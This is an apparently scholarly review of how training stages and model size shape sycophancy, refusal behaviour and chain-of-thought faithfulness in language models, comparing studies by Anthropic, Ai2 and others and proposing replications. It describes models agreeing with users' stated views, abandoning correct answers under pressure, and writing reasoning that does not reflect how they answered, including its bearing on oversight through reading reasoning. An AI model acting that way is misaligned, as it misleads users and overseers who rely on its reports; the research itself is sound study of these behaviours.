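Released checkpoints let researchers measure the effect of a whole training stage. To find out which part of the stage mattered, they have to retrain with that part changed, which public data and code make fairly cheap. By Lambert and colleagues' figures, the final runs for all three stages took about 790 H100-hours at 8B and 7,300 at 70B. At the $3 an hour used earlier, that is roughly $2,400 and $22,000, excluding any search for good settings.

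Lambert and colleagues made several such changes themselves. When they removed the safety datasets from the 8B model's SFT data, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely moved. This suggests that the model's refusals depend heavily on these datasets, which make up about a ninth of the SFT data. The OLMo 2 version of the recipe adds no safety data during reinforcement learning, according to Chang and colleagues, so any change in refusals at that stage is a side effect of training on other tasks.

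Outsiders can follow Ai2's post-training recipe closely. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) changed an OLMo 2 model before post-training, then repeated SFT, DPO and RLVR with Ai2's own scripts. Its DPO configuration matched Ai2's logged run, including the 2,905 training steps, except for the starting model and some file names and tokenizer settings. *WildTrace* (2026) retrained OLMo 3 7B at each of the three stages to test methods for detecting training data.

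*WildTrace* also recorded which prompts affected training, which a downloaded checkpoint can't reveal. Its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples eight responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group, so a prompt teaches the model nothing if all eight get the same reward. In a size series, a 32B model would get all eight right more often than a 1B model, and all eight wrong less often. Two models could therefore train on the same prompts and still learn from different ones, so anyone who builds a matched series with GRPO should publish a list of the prompts that affected each model.

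Small changes in the data can have surprising effects. In one experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages but learned to judge chat messages the wrong way round. The differences between Ai2's mixes are much larger than 2,000 examples. They may not affect safety behaviour, but they are a good reason to check before attributing a difference between model sizes to size itself.

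### Is the newer recipe a better subject?

One view is that researchers should stop trying to rebuild the models of 2022 and study recipes like Ai2's instead. Lambert and colleagues describe the InstructGPT recipe as early work, and developers have since moved to several rounds of training, synthetic as well as human data, and more than one algorithm. If safety findings are meant to warn people about models they will use, it makes sense to test them on models trained in a similar way. A finding that holds only for models trained with PPO on crowdworkers' choices could be correct but no longer matter much.

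There is also some evidence that the choice between PPO and DPO matters less than feared. Lambert and colleagues trained a preference model on the same pairs they used for DPO, then ran PPO against it with the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly lower, and it took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one. However, they hadn't tuned the PPO setup, and their averages mostly measure ability, so two models with the same average can still differ a lot in how readily they agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

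The case against relying on the newer recipe is that it leaves out the suspected cause of several of Anthropic's findings, which is training a model to win human approval. A person may prefer an answer because it agrees with them. In Tülu 3, GPT-4o rates the answers instead of the person who asked, and Ai2 told it to rate honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o may have its own biases, but there's no reason to expect the same ones. If Tülu 3 showed no increase in some behaviour after DPO, the original finding could still be right, because the experiment wouldn't have tested human feedback.

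The SFT baseline may also include effects of RLHF, because GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already post-trained, wrote many of the example responses. Every size of Tülu 3 could learn habits that GPT-4o acquired from RLHF by imitating those responses, before DPO begins. Subtracting the SFT score would then remove part of RLHF's effect.

Current practice is also more varied than the first view suggests. The developers of Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 used preference models, and Ai2 itself extended reinforcement learning in OLMo 3 to general chat, where a program can't check the answer. Some developers still optimise against a learned judge, so the 2022 findings could still apply to new models.

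Ai2's recipe seems better suited to studying how today's open models behave and which training stage is responsible. If one of Anthropic's trends also appeared under this recipe, that would strongly support the original claim, while failing to find it would be much weaker evidence against it.

Researchers could also use only part of the recipe, by taking OLMo 2's SFT models at 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B and training each with PPO on Anthropic's public comparisons, using one shared preference model. Tülu 2.5 already includes PPO models trained on human comparisons, but only at 13B. If Lambert and colleagues ran their PPO test at 8B, like most of their preference experiments, and GPU-hours grow in proportion to model size, all four runs would take around 3,000 GPU-hours, or $9,000. The 1B and 32B models were also fine-tuned on the same SFT data. Only one model in the series would be larger than 22B,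 so the series could test for a steady trend much better than for a threshold.

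## Does sycophancy grow with size before any RLHF?

In 2022 Anthropic reported that its larger base models sided with a user's stated opinions far more often than its smaller ones, and that RLHF hardly changed this. Google found a similar trend in its own base models, but OpenAI's base models barely favoured the user at any size. Anyone can look for the trend in open base models at almost no cost, but testing the effect of RLHF requires a series with both base and RLHF versions at every size.

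### The opinion test

Sycophancy usually means telling people what they want to hear. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) introduced Anthropic's test, which measures a narrow form of it. Each prompt contains an invented user's biography, including their views, followed by a multiple-choice question on the same subject. A user might say that she studies language models and is convinced that making them bigger will solve most problems in her field, then ask whether the model agrees. The prompt stops just before the answer, and the researcher records the probability the model assigns to each option.

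The questions cover politics, philosophy and natural language processing (NLP) research, and have no agreed right answer. With two options and users on both sides, a model that ignores the biography should agree with the user about 50% of the time.

Perez and colleagues found that agreement rose steeply with model size and was similar after any number of RLHF steps, including zero. One reader of their plots estimated that agreement changed by less than 5% over 1,000 steps. In the formula used earlier, b is large, and c and d are close to zero.

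### OpenAI's base models

The result at zero RLHF steps surprised the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the assistant agrees with everyone, so a base model has no obvious reason to make it agree with the user. In 2023 nostalgebraist ran the NLP questions on a range of OpenAI models. The base models scored near 50% at every size, while two post-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, strongly favoured the user's view.

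The OpenAI models were large enough to show the effect. The largest original GPT-3 model, davinci, has 175B parameters, over three times as many as Anthropic's 52B model. An OpenAI researcher also ran the test on the GPT-4 base model and got 56.7% from 1,000 prompts.

A co-author of the Anthropic paper suggested that the two analyses had used different statistics. Anthropic counted the prompts on which the agreeing answer had the higher probability, whereas nostalgebraist averaged its probability. The choice could have mattered a lot, because a model that gives the agreeing answer a probability of 55% on every prompt scores 55% by the average but 100% by the count. When nostalgebraist recomputed the results with Anthropic's statistic, they hardly changed. The recomputed results also rule out a small but constant lean towards the user, which would have shown up in the count.

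The prompts also ended differently. Anthropic's ended with the words "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist had left out. Adding them moved the scores only a little, and in different directions (95% intervals in brackets):

| Base model | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| davinci | 53.7% (51.2–56.4) | 56.7% (56.0–57.5) |
| davinci-002 | 53.5% (51.3–55.8) | 52.6% (52.3–53.0) |

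These intervals are probably too narrow for predicting results on new questions. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2023) describes the NLP set as 32 survey sources combined with 32 identities, so many prompts repeat the same issue with a different biography. Still, this repetition could not plausibly explain the gap between 53% and the strong agreement that Anthropic reported.

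Another suspicion was that Anthropic's "zero-step" models weren't base models. They might have gone through context distillation, as in Anthropic's main RLHF paper, and a model that imitates a polite assistant might well agree with users more. But one of the sycophancy paper's authors said the team had not used context distillation at any stage. Outsiders can't confirm this without the weights, though there's no particular reason to doubt it.

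The remaining explanation is the pretraining data, which nobody in the discussion tested. Perez and colleagues thought that base models might learn to agree from online conversations between people with similar views, for example on Reddit. If Anthropic's data contained more such conversations than OpenAI's, its models could have learned a stronger tendency to agree with a stated view. The three companies' data are private, so this explanation is hard to check on the original models.

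A score near 50% can also come from a bias toward one answer position rather than from ignoring the user. A weak model may always choose option A, and if the user's side is option A half the time, it will score 50% whatever the biography contains. Swapping the options would reveal this. The bias could explain a flat line among small models, but it probably doesn't explain GPT-4's score.

### Google's models and the open chat models

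Anthropic's result also appears in Google's models. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tested PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, at sizes up to 540B. Agreement with the user on questions without correct answers increased with both size and instruction tuning. According to Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, the effect appeared in the base PaLM models from 62B upwards.

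So two companies' base models became more sycophantic with size and a third company's did not. This makes it less likely that Anthropic simply made a mistake, and more likely that differences in data explain the conflicting results.

Google's instruction tuning used example responses rather than RLHF, so post-training can raise sycophancy without any reinforcement learning. OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002 without reinforcement learning, using human-written answers and model answers that people had rated highly. It was much more sycophantic than its predecessor, text-davinci-001, which had the same type of training, so the type of training isn't enough to predict how sycophantic a model will be.

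Ranaldi and Pucci ran the opinion questions on seven chat models, including Llama 2 Chat at 7B, 13B and 70B. Agreement was higher in the larger models. On the political and NLP questions, the 70B model was about 4 points from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the two smaller Llama models were about 8 points away. Ranaldi and Pucci attribute the trend to fine-tuning on human preferences. But they tested no base models, so the trend could have existed before fine-tuning. Meta also trained the smaller models on the 70B model's answers, which may have blurred the trend.

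### Factual questions give a different trend

Later studies mostly use questions with a correct answer, and test whether a user can persuade the model to abandon it. This is easier to score, but the results also depend on how strongly the model preferred the right answer to begin with, since its answer changes only if the pressure towards the wrong one is stronger.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 73% and the wrong one 27%. Its preference for the right answer, measured as the natural logarithm of their ratio, is 1.0. If a user's suggestion lowers this by 1.5, the preference becomes −0.5 and the model's answer flips. A post-trained model that starts at 98% has a preference of 3.9. The same shift lowers it to 2.4, or about 92%, so its answer stays the same. The second model looks less sycophantic even though the suggestion shifted both preferences equally.

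In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) measured the preference for the right answer separately from the push toward a wrong one in 56 open models from 0.3B to 32B. They kept only questions on which the model preferred the right answer, then added text endorsing a wrong one. Endorsements from a very unsure user flipped 17% of answers, those from a very sure user 47%, and those from an expert 55%. Text that described the user, for example as a professor, but endorsed no answer flipped fewer than 1%.

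Among base models, the share of answers that flipped under pressure had no clear relationship with size. Larger base models were more confident in the right answer, but pressure also reduced their confidence slightly more. Among instruct models, the share fell clearly with size, because larger models were much more confident in the right answer and pressure reduced their confidence less.

De Marez and colleagues also compared 23 base models with their instruct versions. Post-training made 17 of them more robust to the most damaging type of pressure. Five of the six exceptions had 4B parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B. On this evidence, post-training often makes small models easier to mislead but protects large ones.

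This is an interaction between size and post-training, but the models come from families such as Qwen3, where the post-training recipe changes with size, so differences in recipe could explain some of it.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, show how large the effect of the recipe could be. They compared five post-trained Qwen models on how strongly they rejected false premises, using a score based on the model's preference for "No" over "Yes":

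| Model | Size | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14B | 19.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that resistance to sycophancy grows roughly with the logarithm of size. But the two 4B models, which come from different generations, differ by 6.7 points, more than the gain from 2B to 4B within Qwen3.5 or from 7B to 14B within Qwen2.5. The larger models come from older generations, so the trend across all five models mixes the effect of size with changes in pretraining and post-training. A size effect remains plausible because the larger model is more resistant in both comparisons within a generation. The comparison doesn't include base models, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

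### One word for two behaviours

Yao and colleagues tracked sycophancy through training using 13 checkpoints from five families of 7B and 8B models, including every stage of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. They again used factual questions and measured how much a suggestion shifted the model's preference.

Every base model already moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Post-training changed the strength of these effects but rarely their order. Across ten such comparisons in each family and dataset, the direction was the same in the base and final models in 196 of 200 cases.

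Much of the movement had little to do with deference, because a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. A similar control would be useful in the opinion test, where the biography could mention a view that the user doesn't hold. If the model moves towards that view, some of its apparent agreement with users is repetition of views mentioned in the prompt.

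Base models behaved differently when the user objected to an answer they had already given. Yao and colleagues had the user reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or another answer. The three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers, abandoning 20% or less in nearly every group of questions. The released models abandoned over half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

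In Tülu 3, the SFT model gave in most often and DPO reduced the rate, while in OLMo 2 the rate rose at every stage. A study that compared only the base and final models would attribute both overall increases to post-training and miss that preference training had opposite effects in the two models.

Yao and colleagues argue that this distinction explains much of the disagreement in earlier work. Anthropic and Google measured agreement with a view already in the prompt, which base models show. Studies of repeated objections measured a behavior that post-training adds. This explanation is convincing for the literature as a whole, but it doesn't account for OpenAI's base models, in which nostalgebraist found almost no agreement using the same kind of prompt as Anthropic.

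They also tested larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 models up to 72B. Suggestions shifted the models' answers by similar amounts at every size. This doesn't support a steep rise in sycophancy with size, but the test covered only factual questions, and a model may respond differently to a user's claim about chemistry than to their politics.

### What RLHF could add

Human preference data gives good reason to expect RLHF to encourage agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of that choice, though truthfulness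 also made a response more likely to be chosen.

Sharma and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise a text that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed. When they instead sampled up to 32 responses from another model and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest, the responses repeated users' mistakes less often. The same preference model can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on how developers use it. These experiments didn't vary model size, so they can't show whether the effect of RLHF depends on it.

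Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for when RLHF increases sycophancy. Let p be the probability that the starting model agrees with the user on a given prompt. For a policy that fully optimises the reward minus the KL penalty,

change in p = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(reward/λ) over agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over the other responses, Z is the same average over all responses, and λ is the KL coefficient. Agreement increases if m₁ is larger than m₀. Because m₁ averages exponentials, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can make it larger than m₀, even if most agreeing responses score poorly.

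The factor p(1 − p) matters for any comparison between sizes. It is largest at 50% and close to zero when the model nearly always agrees or nearly always disagrees. Take the simplest case, in which all agreeing responses get one score and all others get a lower one, and suppose the difference divided by λ is 1:

| Agreement before RLHF | Agreement after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 73% | +23 points |
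| 80% | 92% | +12 points |
| 95% | 98% | +3 points |

If larger base models already agree more, RLHF will therefore seem to affect them less, even if the preference model favours agreement equally at every size. Reporting log-odds as well as percentages would avoid this, since the log-odds rise by exactly 1 in every row.

The formula may also explain why RLHF changed Anthropic's largest models so little, since they may have already agreed almost as often as they could. It explains the small models less well, because they started closer to 50%. Perhaps their RLHF rarely included questions like those in the test, or stopped far from the optimum the formula describes.

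Shapira and colleagues report that reward gaps were common in their experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. That supports the mechanism, but the gap could vary between preference models, so the formula can't replace a measurement at each model size.

### What base models can settle

The studies of base models leave an obvious gap:

| Study | Type of question | Largest base model | Trend with size before post-training |
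| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perez and colleagues | opinion | 52B | steep rise |
| nostalgebraist | opinion | 175B, plus GPT-4 | none, near 50% |
| Wei and colleagues | opinion | 540B | rise |
| De Marez and colleagues | factual | 32B | no clear trend in flips |
| Yao and colleagues | factual | 72B | similar push at every size |

All three studies of opinion questions used a company's private base models, and both studies of open base models used factual questions. Running Anthropic's publicly released opinion questions on Pythia, OPT and BLOOM would provide the missing test of opinion questions on open base models. Running 1,000 prompts through a 175B model, assuming 200 tokens per prompt, would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or roughly ten A100-minutes at the efficiency assumed earlier, although the model needs several GPUs to fit in memory. The test should present the answer options in both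 orders and report both statistics.

Comparing suites could also test the explanation based on pretraining data. OPT's training text included Reddit conversations, unlike Pythia's. If agreement rose with size in OPT but stayed flat in Pythia, conversations between like-minded people would become a more plausible cause. The suites differ in other ways too, so a stronger test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models with and without such conversations. Chang and colleagues' 1B models, which cover 25 pretraining datasets, would be an easier place to start, but finding no difference among them would mean little if the effect appears only in much larger models.

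Testing Anthropic's claim that RLHF leaves the trend almost unchanged requires a series with both a base model and an RLHF model at each size. Havrilla and colleagues' PPO models are a reasonable place to start because, according to Sharma and colleagues' analysis, their preference data rewarded agreement. However, the largest of these models has only 20B parameters. If open base models start agreeing with users only at around 60B, as PaLM apparently did, the test would require applying RLHF to a model such as OPT 66B and to smaller models in the same series. By the earlier estimates, one run at about 66B would cost between $850 and $17,000, excluding any search for good settings.

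## Does stated reasoning become less faithful as RLHF-trained models grow?

In 2023 Anthropic reported that its RLHF-trained models relied most on their written reasoning at 13B parameters and less at larger sizes. Outside researchers found a similar decline in Llama 2 Chat, but gave good reasons to think the measure mostly reflects how capable a model is. Newer studies that define faithfulness differently often find that it improves with size. None of these studies shows what RLHF contributes, because none compares models with and without RLHF at several sizes while keeping the rest of the training the same.

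### The same-answer measure

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. It is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. Faithfulness matters for safety because some researchers hope to supervise models by reading their reasoning, and unfaithful reasoning could mislead them.

Nobody can observe a model's real reasoning directly, so Lanham and colleagues tested for one way the written reasoning could be unfaithful. Written reasoning is "post-hoc" if the model would have given the same answer without it. They asked the model each question with and without step-by-step reasoning and recorded how often the two answers matched. Frequent matches mean the model relied little on its written reasoning.

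In one test question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. If it also chooses 7.2% when it must answer without writing out its reasoning, the question counts as a match, because writing out the multiplication did not change the answer.

The measure is a substitute that takes less compute than two more thorough tests, which Lanham and colleagues ran on a 175B model. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence in one test, and inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there in the other. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The same-answer measure predicted how the benchmarks would rank on these tests, so they used it alone to compare model sizes. That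 is decent evidence that the measure can compare tasks for a single model, but it doesn't show that the measure works for comparing models of different sizes on the same task.

A match also doesn't prove the reasoning is unfaithful, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. A model might already know an answer and still correctly describe how it got there.

A further problem is that a model that is very good at a test will always look unfaithful on it, because most of its answers will be the same with and without reasoning. If a model is right on a share a of the questions without reasoning and a share b with it, it must give the same correct answer on at least a + b − 1 of them. The 175B model scored 96% on the ARC-Easy science questions both ways, so at least 92% of its answers had to match, however faithful its reasoning was. On AQuA it scored 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, which sets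 no minimum.

### Reliance was highest at 13B

Lanham and colleagues compared models from the 2023 series, ranging from 810M to 175B parameters, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured a model's reliance on its reasoning by how often its answers with and without reasoning differed. On seven benchmarks, the 13B model relied on its reasoning more than the 175B model did, and on most, reliance fell with each step up in size from 13B. On six (all but AQuA and the logic test LogiQA), the 13B model also relied on its reasoning more than any smaller model. Plotted against model size, the share of answers that stayed the same is therefore roughly V-shaped and lowest at 13B.

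Lanham and colleagues explain each side of the V separately. They suspect that models below 13B can't yet use reasoning, since it raised their accuracy little or not at all. Models above 13B often don't need it. On four of the benchmarks, the model size that gained the most accuracy from reasoning also relied on it most.

They tested this explanation on addition problems, varying the difficulty by using 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. The share of matches rose with model size at every level of difficulty, and at any given size it was higher for easier sums. This fits the idea that a model relies on written reasoning when it finds a problem hard but manageable.

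If that's right, the turning point should come at a certain level of ability rather than at 13B specifically, and a better-trained model would reach that level at a smaller size. A replication that finds the turning point at a different size could therefore support the original explanation.

### Three substitute families

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, set out to test whether the curve holds for language models in general. They would have liked to include Anthropic's models, but the company's paid interface offered only one size of Claude, and they couldn't tell whether it was one of the models in the original study. The method also requires a researcher to interrupt the model and add text that asks for its answer, which they couldn't do through the interface. They assumed that the original result was valid and ran a generalisation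 test on three families with public weights:

| Family | Sizes | Post-training | Where reliance starts to fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 2023 series (original study) | 810M to 175B | RLHF | 13B |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7B, 13B, 70B | RLHF | below 7B |
| Pythia DPO | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B | DPO on Anthropic's comparisons | 1B |
| FLAN-T5, plus FLAN-UL2 at 20B | 77M, 248M, 783M, 2.85B, 11.3B, 20B | instruction tuning on over 1,800 tasks | no clear trend without FLAN-UL2 |

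They kept the original benchmarks and sampling settings, and concluded that other families also rely less on their stated reasoning once they are capable enough, though not at the same size. The evidence varies a lot between families.

Llama 2 Chat supports the right side of the V. Across the eight benchmarks, the published match rates average 59% at 7B, 60% at 13B and 65% at 70B. Between 7B and 70B, the rate rose on five benchmarks and fell on AQuA, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The turning point "below 7B" is an inference, because the family has no smaller model in which to observe reliance rising. On addition problems, Llama 2 relied on its reasoning most at 13B, for both two-digit and three-digit sums. So the turning point varied by task even within this family, although three sizes are too few to locate it precisely.

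**Pythia DPO** is much weaker evidence. Bentham and colleagues report the benchmarks with the answer options in their original order and also with the options shuffled, using the same new order with and without reasoning. These are the average shares of matching answers:

| Order of options | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 98% | 82% | 88% | 24% | 29% | 30% |
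| Shuffled | 99% | 99% | 85% | 36% | 32% | 29% |

In the original order, matches rise slightly after 1B. With the options shuffled, they keep falling, so there is no turning point at 1B. The Llama 2 averages barely change, at 58%, 60% and 65%. The Pythia models also can't do these tests. On ARC-Easy, where guessing gets about 25%, every size scored between 22% and 29%, with or without reasoning. A change in how often these models repeat a guess is weak evidence of whether their reasoning is faithful.

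FLAN-T5 showed no particular trend until Bentham and colleagues added FLAN-UL2, a more capable model with a separate name and training history. Some of the published figures for this family also look wrong. On ARC-Easy, the 2.85B and 11.3B models have exactly the same two accuracy scores and share of matches as the 77M model, and those accuracy scores are about half those of the 248M model.

### Correcting for a favourite letter

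The smallest Pythia model shows how the original measure can mislead. On ARC-Easy, it gave the same answer with and without reasoning every time, which is the worst possible score for faithfulness, but it answered only 23% of the questions correctly. On TruthfulQA, where the correct option was always A in the version used, it scored 100% without reasoning. Its score fell to 26% after the options were shuffled, apparently because it had just been picking A.

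Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing:

normalised score = share of same answers with and without reasoning ÷ share of same letters after shuffling

For the second share, the model answers each question twice without reasoning, with the options in a different order the second time. This distinguishes a model that can answer the question, which will choose the same option in its new position, from one that is biased towards a particular letter, which will choose that letter again.

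These invented figures show the effect:

| Model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, with a favourite letter | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Capable | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.33 |

The small model looks less faithful before the correction, but the capable model looks less faithful by a wide margin after it. The corrected score is a ratio that can exceed 1, so a score of 2.33 can't be read as a percentage of unfaithful reasoning.

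With this correction, the high scores of the small Pythia models dropped relative to the rest, and the V in the Pythia scores became much shallower. Larger Llama 2 models still looked less faithful. The corrected score was also closely tied to accuracy. Across all models and benchmarks, a linear fit on accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5% for the original.

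Bentham and colleagues infer that the measure may capture little more than accuracy. They reject the idea that a more accurate model must have less faithful reasoning, because it would imply that a model with plausible explanations reasons differently from people whenever it solves the task well. They suggest that large models may instead store the content of the written steps in their parameters and can use it without writing it down. One could test this by finding where a model stores the information for a step, altering it there and seeing whether the answer changes.

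Some of the correlation comes from the formula itself. On a four-option test, a model that always knows the answer gives matching answers 100% of the time. It keeps the same letter only when shuffling happens to leave the answer in place, about 25% of the time, so its score is 1.00 ÷ 0.25, or 4. A model that always picks A scores 1.00 ÷ 1.00, or 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.25 ÷ 0.25, which is also 1. The score must therefore rise from 1 to 4 between no ability and perfect ability, whatever part the reasoning plays. The R² of 0.74 is a good reason to distrust the measure, as Bentham and colleagues do, but we learn little about the models from it.

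Lanham and colleagues had already proposed ability as the cause of their curve, so the two teams disagree less about the mechanism than about whether to call the result unfaithfulness. Whether that label fits depends on what the stated reasoning is used for. Someone monitoring a model for harmful plans wants to know whether it has to write a plan down to carry it out, so low reliance on written reasoning is a problem even if it comes entirely from greater ability. But the measure is little help in judging whether an explanation is accurate.

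### Other measures often improve with size

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) call these two properties causal and explanatory faithfulness in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. Reasoning is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, and an explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model made its decision. The same-answer measure concerns causal faithfulness, while Siegel and colleagues studied explanatory faithfulness.

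One test of faithfulness inserts a random word into a question, checks whether the model's answer changes, and then checks whether its explanation mentions the word. A faithful model should mention words that changed its answer more often than words that didn't. In one case, "the building" became "the greyish building" in a description of a man sweeping the ground. Qwen 2.5 72B had been almost certain that the text left open whether he was outdoors. With the extra word, it gave a 94% probability that the text implied he was outdoors, but its explanation never mentioned "greyish".

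Among 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500M to 72B parameters, the larger models in each family did better on this test. In the study's 34 pairs of base and instruct models, instruction tuning let researchers control the length of explanations, but it didn't clearly make models better at mentioning the words that mattered and leaving out those that didn't. Training recipes can change with size within these families, so the pairs can't isolate an effect of RLHF. Siegel and colleagues also note that they used common-sense questions, which give an accurate model no incentive to hide how it reached its answer.

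*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found an even steeper trend. The model edits a text in a way that should change its own prediction, and the explanation is faithful if the prediction does change. Each doubling of model size roughly doubled the odds of success. At that rate, if a model succeeds half the time, one twice its size would succeed about 67% of the time, and one four times its size about 80%. The estimate is descriptive, because it uses average scores from the same few datasets and model families.

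These results don't contradict Anthropic's curve, because a large model could rely less on its written reasoning and also be better at describing what influenced it.

Size doesn't always predict reliance on reasoning either. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared a MiniMax model with Qwen3.5-122B, both of which use 10B parameters per token. Written reasoning was necessary 37% of the time for the MiniMax model and 0% for the Qwen model. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks best predicted this reliance in the paper's sample. OpenAI and DeepSeek models fit this pattern, but Grok and Gemini did not. Like the earlier 12-model study, this one mixes model families and training recipes.

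### The missing comparison without RLHF

Every model in Anthropic's curve was trained with RLHF. Bentham and colleagues tested Llama 2 Chat, which was also trained with RLHF, but not the Llama 2 base models. Their Pythia models were all trained with DPO. Their FLAN-T5 models had no preference training, but there were no preference-trained versions to compare them with. In the formula used earlier, these studies can at best estimate b + d, not d alone.

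Lanham and colleagues list this among their limitations. They suggest that base models might rely more on what they have just written, because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, whereas RLHF rewards the overall quality of a response. If so, RLHF might lower this reliance by about the same amount at every size, and base models would then show the same decline above 13B. Or it might lower reliance more in large models, and the decline would then be weaker or absent in base models. The explanation based on ability predicts the first result. Anthropic could have tested which is right with the checkpoints it saved during RLHF, but the study shows only one curve for each benchmark.

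Outsiders could start with the base versions of Llama 2, which Meta released at 7B, 13B and 70B. Comparing them with the chat models wouldn't be conclusive, because Meta trained the smaller chat models on the 70B model's answers. But if the base models showed the same rise from 7B to 70B, RLHF wouldn't be needed to explain it.

### GRPO and DPO on Qwen 2.5

*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, December 2025) comes closer to a matched recipe, though it compares two training methods and leaves out the untrained models. Mohammadi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 instruct models at 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B on school maths problems. DPO used about 1,200 pairs of preferred and rejected solutions. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, used a similar number of problems and rewarded correct numbers and the right format. The learning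 rate was the same throughout.

They scored the reasoning in two ways on 200 test problems. An entailment model judged whether the written reasoning logically implied a reference explanation, and Gemma 3 27B rated its coherence and correctness. The results at the smallest and largest sizes were:

| | DPO, 1.5B | DPO, 14B | GRPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 31.5% | 74.0% | 25.0% | 75.5% |
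| Entailment score | 0.313 | 0.314 | 0.476 | 0.491 |
| Gemma's rating (0 to 1) | 0.134 | 0.576 | 0.120 | 0.748 |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that GRPO produces more faithful reasoning than DPO, but only in larger models. Gemma's ratings fit this, with GRPO slightly behind at 1.5B and 0.17 ahead at 14B. But GRPO's lead in the entailment scores hardly depended on size, at 0.16 for 1.5B and 0.18 for 14B.

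Neither score measures faithfulness as Lanham and colleagues or Siegel and colleagues use the term. A model could guess the answer, then write a correct and coherent solution unrelated to how it got that answer, and still score high on both. The study also gives no scores for the models before DPO or GRPO, so it's unclear how much of the improvement with size came from this training.

The 3B models did worse than the 1.5B ones, with accuracy of 16.5% after DPO and 5.5% after GRPO. At 7B, accuracy rose to 43.5% and 72.0%, respectively. Mohammadi and colleagues blame settings that didn't suit the 3B model. Formatting may be another cause, as it was for the 3B model's low starting score in Li's experiments on the same family. A V-shaped curve in a series with one run at each size may therefore come from problems like these rather than from model size.

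### Every stage of OLMo 3, at two sizes

The closest thing to a test with and without post-training comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They ask whether an explanation helps an observer to predict what the model will do next. The model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then guesses what the first would say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

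score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. An explanation that makes the predictions worse gets a negative score.

The scores of 18 released models ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Scores rose steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise with size in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly and that size stops mattering once a model is moderately capable. In Qwen 3, the share of explanations that misled every observer fell from 15.1% at 0.6B to 7.4% at 32B. GPT-5.2, at 7.7%, was no better than the 32B Qwen model.

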